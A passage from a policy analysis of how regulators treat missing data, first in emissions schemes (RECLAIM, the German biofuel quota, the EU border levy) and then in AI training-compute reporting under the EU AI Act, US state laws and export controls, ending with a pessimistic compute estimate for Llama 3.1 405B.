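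The district credits the improvement to growing experience with the equipment and to the certification of monitors. It is unclear how much the harsh default sped up certification. An operator with an uncertified monitor had a financial reason to hurry, since it needed credits for emissions it may never have released. But the district blames many of the delays on technical problems, and operators could not get a monitor certified while engineers were still working out how to test it, whatever the default. The district set up a working group of plant representatives, consultants and its own staff to solve these problems. It also notes that reliable calibration gas became easier to obtain and that testing laboratories came to know the plants better. The district had certified most monitors by the start of the 1997 compliance year, but it took until the end of 1999, about six years after the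 market opened, to certify or provisionally approve almost all of them.

Credit prices allow another rough check. During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, power plants ran harder and credit prices soared. An overstated tonne cost much more than before, so operators had more reason to avoid gaps. In May 2001 the district stopped power plants from buying NOx credits from the other participants, to steady the market. The NOx share fell from 9.6 percent in 1999 to 6.5 percent in 2000, rose to 8.1 percent in 2001, and fell to 3.4 percent in 2002, when the worst of the crisis was over. These figures do not follow the price closely enough to confirm that it had an effect. They do not rule one out either, because repairing or replacing a monitor takes time and hard-worked equipment may break down more often.

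### Where the maximum is not a threat

In 2003, refineries accounted for 51 percent of the NOx and 78 percent of the SOx that RECLAIM plants calculated from missing-data rules. AQMD treats this as reassuring because refineries tend to run at full capacity day and night, so a high substitute value is close to their real emissions. But this also means that a high substitute value gives refineries little incentive to avoid gaps in their data.

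A refinery that emits 95 tonnes a day and could emit at most 100 needs credits for 5 extra tonnes if it loses a day of data and must report the maximum. A boiler with the same maximum that normally emits 40 tonnes a day needs credits for 60 extra tonnes. The rule costs the boiler's operator twelve times as much, although the boiler's missing record is no more important to the regulator. The refineries' large share shows that much of the remaining substitute data came from the plants with the least to lose from it, but that share may simply reflect their size, so it does not prove that they were careless.

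The rules also differed by size of source. The largest equipment needed continuous monitors and daily reports, while mid-sized NOx sources could use a fuel meter and report monthly. If the meter failed, the operator could use average or maximum values from earlier periods. The district considered those estimates reasonably representative, so they penalized missing data less than assuming the source ran continuously at full capacity. Comparing data gaps between the two groups would not show whether higher defaults led to more complete reporting, because the groups also used different instruments.

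Some of the data treated as missing in RECLAIM had been measured but arrived late or not at all. The largest sources sent daily reports to the district's computer by telephone line, and an operator could be required to ignore its own monitor's readings if a report arrived late. Communication errors were often hard to detect, so an operator might believe it had sent a report that the district never received. The district then set up a website where operators could check which reports had arrived and resend the missing ones. This reduced the use of substitute data without improving the measurements, and the default gave operators a reason to check the site.

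### Complete records can still be inaccurate

High availability means only that a monitor produced data that met the quality rules. Both American schemes therefore test monitors against a reference method, with a contractor taking its own measurements at the same time. Acid Rain Program monitors passed 98.1 percent of these tests between January 1995 and June 1996, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data*. RECLAIM monitors passed every test that operators submitted electronically for 2003 and 2004, including 370 tests of NOx concentration in 2004.

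The RECLAIM tests allowed an error of up to 20 percent for concentration and 15 percent for flow, and private laboratories approved by the district carried them out. A perfect pass rate under these limits is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. As a conservative correction, an operator might have to adjust its data upwards if a test showed that its monitor read too low compared with the reference method. Operators therefore could not gain much from a monitor known to read slightly low.

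Operators with accurate monitors could also test them less often. RECLAIM required tests twice a year, but only once a year if the error in every measurement was 7.5 percent or less. In the first 18 months of the Acid Rain Program, monitors met a similar standard for less frequent tests in 94.5 percent of cases. This incentive comes from lower testing costs, so it would work even if the rules for missing data were lenient.

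Testing a monitor was sometimes expensive for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Some equipment stood idle for seven months or longer, and operators had to start it up just to test the monitor. In January 2005 the district changed the rules so that these operators could pass a simpler check with bottled gas and delay the full test until the end of the next quarter. A high default would have been a poor solution, because it would have made missing a test more expensive without making the test easier.

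### German biofuels

The German biofuel quota differs because suppliers gain from reporting low emissions. From 2007, fuel suppliers had to sell a minimum share of biofuel. In 2009 parliament decided to replace this requirement with a greenhouse gas quota from 2015 to improve the fuels' climate balance, according to the environment ministry's draft amendment, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes* (BMUB, 2014). Under a volume quota, a fuel that barely meets the sustainability rules counts as much as one with far lower emissions. The greenhouse gas quota uses the emissions on each batch's certificate, so suppliers need less biofuel if their certificates show larger savings.

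A batch without a certificate counts as fossil fuel. This is about as unfavourable as a default can be, because the supplier gets no credit for a fuel it paid extra for. The certificate may contain either the producer's own data or the default value from the EU's Renewable Energy Directive. For sugar beet ethanol from a distillery that burns natural gas in a conventional plant, EU (2018) sets a typical greenhouse gas saving of 67 percent and a default of 59 percent if the distillery makes no biogas from its waste, and 77 and 73 percent if it does.

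The table below shows approximately what a supplier can claim for 100 terajoules of sugar beet ethanol. The same energy from fossil petrol would cause 9,330 tonnes of emissions.

| Evidence | Saving | Tonnes credited |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | None | 0 |
| Certificate with the default value, no biogas | 59 percent | 5,500 |
| Certificate with the German average for 2024 | 83.5 percent | 7,800 |

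A supplier using the default would need about 42 percent more ethanol to earn the same credit as a supplier using average German figures. Suppliers would therefore pay more for ethanol with good data, so distilleries that had the data would earn more.

If many producers still relied on the defaults, their fuel should cluster at the published values. There was some sign of this in 2023, when 48 percent of the sugar beet ethanol that counted towards the quota saved between 70 and 75 percent, a range that includes the 73 percent default. In 2024 only 0.1 percent fell in that range and 2.7 percent in the range around the 59 percent default, while about 86 percent saved more than 80 percent. By then few producers of beet ethanol can have been using either default unchanged. But this ethanol made up less than 1 percent of German biofuel, so one or two distilleries could account for the whole change.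 Some producers may also have reported accurate data that happened to match the 73 percent default.

Rapeseed biodiesel, a larger category, had an average saving of 76.6 percent in 2024, far above the default of 47 percent. That implies emissions of about 22 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, compared with 95.1 grams for diesel. The directive's published value for growing the rapeseed alone is 32 grams. Producers can only have reached 22 grams by replacing that value with a lower one or by using the directive's deductions, such as the one for carbon that improved farming stores in the soil.

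The greenhouse gas quota does not explain all of this. Since 2018 a biofuel has needed a saving of at least 50 percent to count in Germany, so producers of rapeseed biodiesel needed better figures than the default to sell into the quota at all. The reward for each further gram saved explains why they might go well beyond 50 percent, but a firm that had already collected data to pass the minimum would have needed fairly little extra work to report the full saving.

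The national averages also improved for reasons other than better reporting. Biofuels in the quota cut emissions by 87.4 percent on average in 2022 and by 96.0 percent in 2024. Over the same period, suppliers turned to biomethane and liquefied biomethane. Much of this gas is counted as having negative emissions, probably because the directive credits gas made from manure with avoiding the methane that the manure would otherwise have released. The table shows the effect of leaving out the two gases.

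| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the two gases in biofuel energy | 3.5 percent | 4.4 percent | 10.9 percent |
| Average emissions of all biofuels, grams per megajoule | 12.0 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Average emissions without the two gases | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.1 |

Without the two gases, average emissions fell by only about 9 percent in two years. The quota may well have encouraged suppliers to buy these gases, as a policy that rewards lower emissions should. But the average combines the effect of changes in which fuels people buy with the effect of changes in how many producers report their own data.

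Waste-based fuels also complicate the comparison. They made up 66 percent of the energy in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023 and 46 percent in 2022. The directive counts waste as having no emissions until someone collects it, so a biodiesel made from used cooking oil can show a high saving even if its producer measured very little. A high average saving for these fuels is therefore almost no evidence of the quality of the records.

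The figures for 2022 to 2024 also come too late to show what changed in 2015. A study of the switch would need to compare how many batches used default values in, say, 2013 and 2016, and allow for any change in the fuels themselves. Even then, less use of defaults would not necessarily mean more accurate reporting, because a certificate with a low figure is worth more whether or not the figure is right. The German record supports only the conclusion that many crop-based producers obtained figures lower than the default once low figures were valuable and a high one could shut them out. How accurate those figures are depends on the certifiers.

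### The EU's border levy

The EU's border levy will eventually provide better evidence than any of these schemes, since it covers thousands of plants in many countries and uses different mark-ups for different goods. During the trial period from October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers reported embedded emissions without paying for them. The Commission received enough usable reports to revise some of its default values, which means some foreign producers supplied data even though a high default cost them nothing, presumably because their customers had to file a report.

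Those reports may have been more representative than later ones. In the trial period, the operator of a high-emission plant had no financial reason to hide its emissions. Now that the importer has to pay, operators of plants with emissions well above their country's average will usually not report them. The Commission has to revise the default values by December 2027, and it could set them too low if it relies too heavily on data from the plants that report.

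Suppose a country has five equally large steel plants that emit 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The average is 2.5 tonnes, and the default for 2026, with a 10 percent mark-up, is 2.75. If verification is cheap, the three plants with the lowest emissions report and the other two do not. The mark-up then rises to 20 percent, and the new default depends on which plants officials include in the average.

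| Average based on | Average | Default with 20 percent mark-up | Plants that gain by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five plants | 2.5 | 3.0 | The first three, while the fourth breaks even |
| Only the plants that reported | 2.0 | 2.4 | The first two |
| Only the plants that did not report | 3.25 | 3.9 | All five |

If the officials used only the verified reports, the default would fall and the plant at 2.5 tonnes would stop reporting, despite the higher mark-up. To avoid this, they would need an independent estimate of the country's total emissions, as in Cicala and colleagues' disclosure model.

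The first declarations will also be hard to interpret because there may be too few verifiers. The Commission phased in the mark-up partly for this reason, apparently accepting that many importers would start with default values. Verifiers must finish their checks between the end of 2026 and the September 2027 deadline, and one that can check ten plants in that time will probably take the largest customers first.

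An importer may therefore use a default in 2027 because the plant has high emissions, because the shipment is too small to justify the cost of a visit, or because it could not find a verifier. The declarations alone may not show which reason applied. Widespread use of defaults in the first year would not prove that the mark-up has failed, since even a plant that would save a lot of money by reporting needs a verifier to check its figures.

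Fertiliser could serve as a comparison group, because its mark-up stays at 1 percent while the mark-up on most other goods rises from 10 to 30 percent by 2028. Suppose that importers use defaults for 80 percent of both steel and fertiliser in 2026, and that in 2027 the share falls to 55 percent for steel and 70 percent for fertiliser. Suppose also that verifiers became easier to find for both goods. The 10-point fall for fertiliser then gives a rough idea of how much the share for steel would have fallen without the higher mark-up, which might account for the other 15 points of steel's 25-point fall.

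The comparison would depend on the assumption that the two industries would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Fertiliser and steel plants differ in how many there are, how much their emissions vary and how many ship to Europe. The allowance deductions also shrink over time, which raises the charges on the two goods by different amounts, and revising the default values would change the incentive to report. Researchers could improve the test by comparing plants within the steel industry. The rising mark-up should matter most to plants whose emissions are between 10 and 30 percent above their country's average, because they gain from the default at first and lose from it later. Plants below the average have a reason to report from the start, so a large rise in their reporting would point to better access to verifiers. But identifying the dirtier plants before they report would require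 independent estimates of their emissions. The effect of the first increase in the mark-up will also not be visible until importers declare their 2027 goods in 2028.

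## What happens today when a training-compute figure is missing?

In most cases, no default value replaces a missing training-compute figure. The European Union expects AI developers to approximate a figure they cannot calculate exactly and to explain how they did it. California and New York base legal duties on a compute threshold but have no rule for missing data. American export controls contain a pessimistic presumption for cases where nobody supplies a figure, but it applies to chips, not training runs.

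### How much is missing

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Closed models are available only through the developer's own service or its partners. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for training-compute figures for 62 systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | Without one |
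|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 19 |

The 19 include every closed system in the sample released in 2026. The figures for the other 43 come mainly from public databases, such as the one run by the research institute Epoch AI, so many are outsiders' estimates rather than audited totals.

Costa calls the 62 systems an audit sample, not a census. He chose them partly because they had the records he needed for a forecast, so open-weight models with no compute estimate may have been less likely to be included. The shares could differ in a full list of models, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two groups.

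The systems with missing figures are fairly well known. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had tested all 19 closed systems without a compute estimate. Overall, it had tested 26 of the 27 closed systems and none of the open-weight ones, and only seven systems had both a METR result and a compute estimate. Outsiders therefore know roughly how capable the 19 systems are but not how much computation went into them.

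Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because anyone can count their parameters, and their developers often report how much text they trained on. Multiplying the two numbers gives a fair idea of the compute. Developers of closed models may keep both numbers secret.

The audit covers only public information. A developer may have an exact private log, or may have given the figure to a regulator in confidence. A gap in the public record therefore differs from a lost meter reading at a power station, where even the operator may not know the true value.

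### Why the gaps are not random

Costa argues that whether a compute figure is disclosed depends on how a developer releases its models, on its habits and on the date. Filling the gaps with an average of the known figures would assume that these factors make no difference. If a laboratory accidentally dropped one fuel sample in twenty, by contrast, the other nineteen would still give a good average, because the accident had nothing to do with the quality of the fuel.

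In a hypothetical market, four open-weight models used 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and four closed models used 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10^26. Only the open-weight figures are disclosed, and they average 3.5 × 10^24. If a regulator assigned that average to the closed models, all four would fall below a threshold of 10^25, although all of them exceed it. The estimate for the largest would be less than a hundredth of the true figure.

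The error could also go the other way, because some closed models are small and cheap, and a developer may keep their compute secret to hide its costs from competitors. Economists would expect such a developer to disclose the figure if staying silent did it serious harm, as the seller of apples does in Grossman's example. Silence currently does a developer little harm, so it is weak evidence that a model used a lot of compute.

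### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

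The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than this and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold may be if its abilities are unusually broad.

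Missing figures already leave outsiders unsure which models exceed 10^23 FLOP. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published by The Stack, reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level. Another 126, more than a third of the 327 candidates, might have been above it.

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

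The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Act's presumption resembles a conservative default, because the provider has to disprove an unfavourable assumption. But the assumption is that a model with a high compute figure poses a high risk. The Act does not presume that a missing figure is high. If nobody establishes that a model passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider has nothing to rebut.

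The threshold may change, because the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with technology (text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.

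The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025, both in the document and on its download page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, which could suggest that they have been revised. However, it describes the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes.

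### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods, and a provider may choose either or use another. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate × utilisation

A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it can perform according to its specification, and utilisation is the share of that rate it achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

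One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak rate of 300 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50 percent:

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

That is just above the lower threshold, but at 45 percent utilisation the total would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below it. Whether the model passes the threshold therefore depends on the assumed utilisation rate, which only the developer's own measurements could confirm.

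The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many large language models it comes down to a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula applies to dense models, in which every parameter processes every token, and would overstate the compute of a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

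The first method depends on logs of chip use, and the second on the model's design and the amount of text it processed. A provider that has lost one set of records can often use the other, much as a power station's operator can infer how much coal it burned from the steam it produced.

A provider's total for the 10^25 threshold should generally include all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including both the main training run and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). It should also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the provider discarded.

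The guidelines exclude some other compute, such as safety testing and failed experiments. They also exclude the training of the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A small model distilled from a very large one can therefore have a low total. A provider that logged only the hours its chips were busy, and not what they were used for, would have trouble separating these categories later.

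### What a provider does with incomplete data

A provider's estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The guidelines explain that exact figures can be hard to get, especially before training is finished. The provider is expected to document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

The margin allows for error in both directions, unlike a conservative estimate in emissions reporting. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Its best estimate is below the 10^25 threshold, so it doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure may be above it. If the provider had to estimate conservatively, as under EU emissions rules, any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 would count as over the threshold.

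The provider must make its first estimate before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep monitoring its compute, because later training can take the model over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and describes its method, including any approximations "where precise information is not available".

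That phrase is the closest the guidelines come to a general rule for missing data. It requires the provider to give an explanation, but not to add a margin, choose the higher of two plausible figures or use a published value. In this respect the EU treats missing compute data much as the American greenhouse gas programme treats a missing fuel quantity, for which the operator enters its best estimate and keeps the records.

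The guidelines are similarly lenient about old training data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If they no longer have some information about their training data, or if finding it would be disproportionately hard, they may disclose the gap and justify it in their copyright policy and data summary.

### A substitute for somebody else's figure

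One provision does replace an unknown compute figure with a fixed value. It applies to companies that modify another developer's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model, but it may not know the original figure because the first developer never published it.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines replace it with the legal threshold. The limit on the modification then becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. The examples below use invented figures for the original model.

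| Original model | Its real training compute | Limit if the figure is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the first model would escape a provider's duties only if it knew the model's original training compute. In the third row, not knowing that figure makes the limit about 60 times stricter. The substitute value is normally the lowest compute a model in its class would have, so it usually disadvantages a company that lacks the data.

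This is in effect a conservative default for training compute, although the Commission does not call it one or present it as an incentive. It gives the modifying company a reason to ask for the figure or work it out from the published parameters. But the incentive falls on the wrong company, because the original developer has the figure and loses nothing directly by withholding it. The developer might lose customers who want to make large modifications, but the Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

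The substitute can also be too lenient. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. If training the original model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true limit would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the substitute would raise it to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### If the provider does not answer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider for ignoring a request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €60 million for a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover,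 for one with a turnover of €100 million.

If a provider fails to notify the European Commission of a model that has passed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk. The provider's extra duties then date from when the model met the condition for that status, so failing to notify doesn't delay their legal start date. But the Commission must first conclude that the model met the condition.

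The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model without knowing its FLOP count, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. One criterion is training compute, which the Commission may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. It could therefore use electricity bills or cloud invoices, as an emissions authority uses a gas supplier's invoices when a meter has failed.

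Unlike an emissions authority under Article 70, the Commission may act but doesn't have to. The AI Act also gives it no default figure to use, so it would have to build its case from whatever evidence it could get.

The EU's AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 unnamed companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply a breach. How the Commission treats a company that replies without a usable compute figure will show more about the rules for missing data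 than the guidelines do.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other material modification. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

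The law contains no formula for estimating compute, no error margin and no substitute figure. It does require a developer that removes confidential passages from its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it does not require the developer to keep a log of GPU-hours.

A developer near the threshold therefore decides for itself whether the law applies, using its own choice of method. If California's attorney general disagreed, the state would presumably have to show from the developer's own records that the model had passed 10^26 operations. Poor records would make that harder to prove and so favor the developer, whereas under a conservative default they would count against it.

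New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a requirement that the compute for a frontier model cost more than $100 million. A developer that owns its chips has no invoice for a training run, so the bill valued the compute at average published cloud computing prices. For example, 40 million GPU-hours at a published price of $3 each would count as $120 million, even if the developer's own costs were half that.

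The published price is a neutral default value. It estimates what the compute would cost on the open market, with no margin added against the developer. Someone still has to know the number of GPU-hours, which is the hardest part. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Neither state sets a figure for a developer that cannot document its compute.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

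In autumn 2026, people in Washington argued publicly about where to set the threshold. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The bill classified models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

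David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

The argument resumed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), it included mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditors with "employee-like access" to the companies. Such auditors could in principle check a company's compute logs. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes critics who think the outline is too weak.

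Sacks replied the same day that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He argued that the rule would protect established companies from competition, because large laboratories could afford to comply more easily than small developers.

This objection is about fixed costs, which a low compute threshold does not have to impose on small firms. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties whatever the threshold. But a low threshold makes record-keeping matter to more companies. A developer at 5 × 10^24 FLOP can ignore a limit of 10^26 but has to be careful about one of 10^25.

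Both sides rely on figures that the public cannot check. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed 2026 release in his sample, so there is little independent evidence that the leading models are at 10^27 FLOP. An Anthropic researcher has stated that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but did not explain how the compute was counted. Both claims could be true, because other companies may have used more compute and the compute may have been counted differently.

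The choice of method can determine the result. A hypothetical model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in its original training run, 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data.

| What the developer counts | Total | Position relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run only | 6 × 10^25 | Below |
| Training run and reinforcement learning, which California's law names | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
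| The same plus synthetic data, as under the EU guidelines | 1.4 × 10^26 | Above |

All three totals are above 10^25. Saying that this model used "less than 10^26 FLOP" would be true for the first total and false for the other two. If most of the 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 as California counts compute, they fall outside its definition of a frontier model, but a federal threshold of 10^25 might include them. Nobody outside the company can work out which thresholds apply without the breakdown.

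### Chips that are presumed to be controlled

American export controls penalise a missing number more heavily than any of these AI laws do. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A few months earlier, analysts had found a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. A foundry may not know what a customer plans to do with a chip, and a dishonest customer will not reveal those plans.

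The rule therefore presumes that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or newer technology is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres, so exporting it to a restricted destination requires a licence. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is on an approved or authorised list. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most recent phone chips are below this limit, unlike large AI chips.

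The count can itself be an estimate:

approximate transistor count = chip area × transistors per square millimetre that the process can achieve

If a chip measures 200 square millimetres and its process can achieve 90 million transistors per square millimetre, multiplying the two gives 18 billion transistors, so the chip passes. This formula tends to overstate the real number because few chips are packed to the maximum density everywhere. The test is simple for exporters, and a chip that passes it is very unlikely to be over the limit.

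The export rules also count a chip's computing power at its rated maximum. They multiply its peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800, more than three times the main control limit of 4,800. The score is the same even if users never exceed half the peak rate.

The foundry rule has two advantages that a rule for training compute would lack. The foundry always knows which process it used, so it can tell when the presumption applies without asking the customer. The company that attests to the count also has less to gain from a false answer than the customer does, though it wants the customer's business. For a training run, the developer is often the only party that knows both how many chips it used and what they were doing.

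## How could a pessimistic compute figure be calculated?

The simplest pessimistic figure for a training run assumes that every chip worked at its peak rate for the whole time the developer had it. For two large models with public records, this figure is about three times the compute that their training probably used. It can double if nobody can show which number format the developer used, and missing dates can raise it much further.

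### The theoretical compute budget

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examine what companies that rent out computing power could tell regulators about their customers. They call the computing power a customer can use, multiplied by the time it has access, the customer's compute budget. An empirical budget relies on measurements, such as the counters inside chips that record how many instructions they have carried out. A theoretical budget needs only the rental contract and the chip's specification:

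ceiling = number of chips × seconds available × peak rate

This is the hardware-based formula in the EU guidelines with utilisation set at 100 percent. When Heim and colleagues calculate the budget from billing data, they also multiply by an assumed average utilisation, which gives a central estimate. Omitting that factor gives an upper bound.

A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It cannot have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP on those chips in that time, so a regulator interested only in that threshold needs no further information. If the maximum is above the threshold, the regulator knows only that a training run above the threshold was possible.

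### Which records support the figure

Each term in the full formula depends on a different record, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Term | Record | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Purchase records or a rental contract | The seller or cloud provider |
| Time | Job logs that show when each chip started and stopped | The cloud provider, from its bills |
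| Peak rate | The chip's specification and the number format used in training | Anyone for the specification, but few outsiders for the format |
| Utilisation | Measured throughput per chip | The cloud provider in part, from data on chip activity or power use |
| Which hours belong to the run | Start and end dates, and a list of the training stages | Usually only the developer |

Cloud providers already collect billing data, which Heim and colleagues judge would be very hard or impossible for customers to alter. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their data centres running. They normally cannot inspect a customer's code, which would show the number format. Chip-hours are harder to confirm when a developer owns its data centre, because there is no outside cloud provider.

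In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about a model's design. They want developers to record the cluster's specifications for each training phase, the measured utilisation, the duration, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips taking part and their utilisation, rather than insist on a log for every chip.

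Chips could eventually provide stronger evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes functions built into chips that could support verifiable reports of training compute without exposing trade secrets. These functions would need protection against tampering by the chips' owners, and researchers are still working on how to provide it.

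### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model released in July 2024, on Nvidia H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the total at 30.84 million GPU-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, the ceiling is:

30,840,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. It matches the architecture-based formula, since the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

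6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The ceiling is 2.9 times as high, which implies an average utilisation of about 35 percent. Chips fall short of their peak rate because they wait for data to move through memory and because some calculations must finish before others can start. Meta measured utilisation of 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips, and 38 percent when it trained on very long texts.

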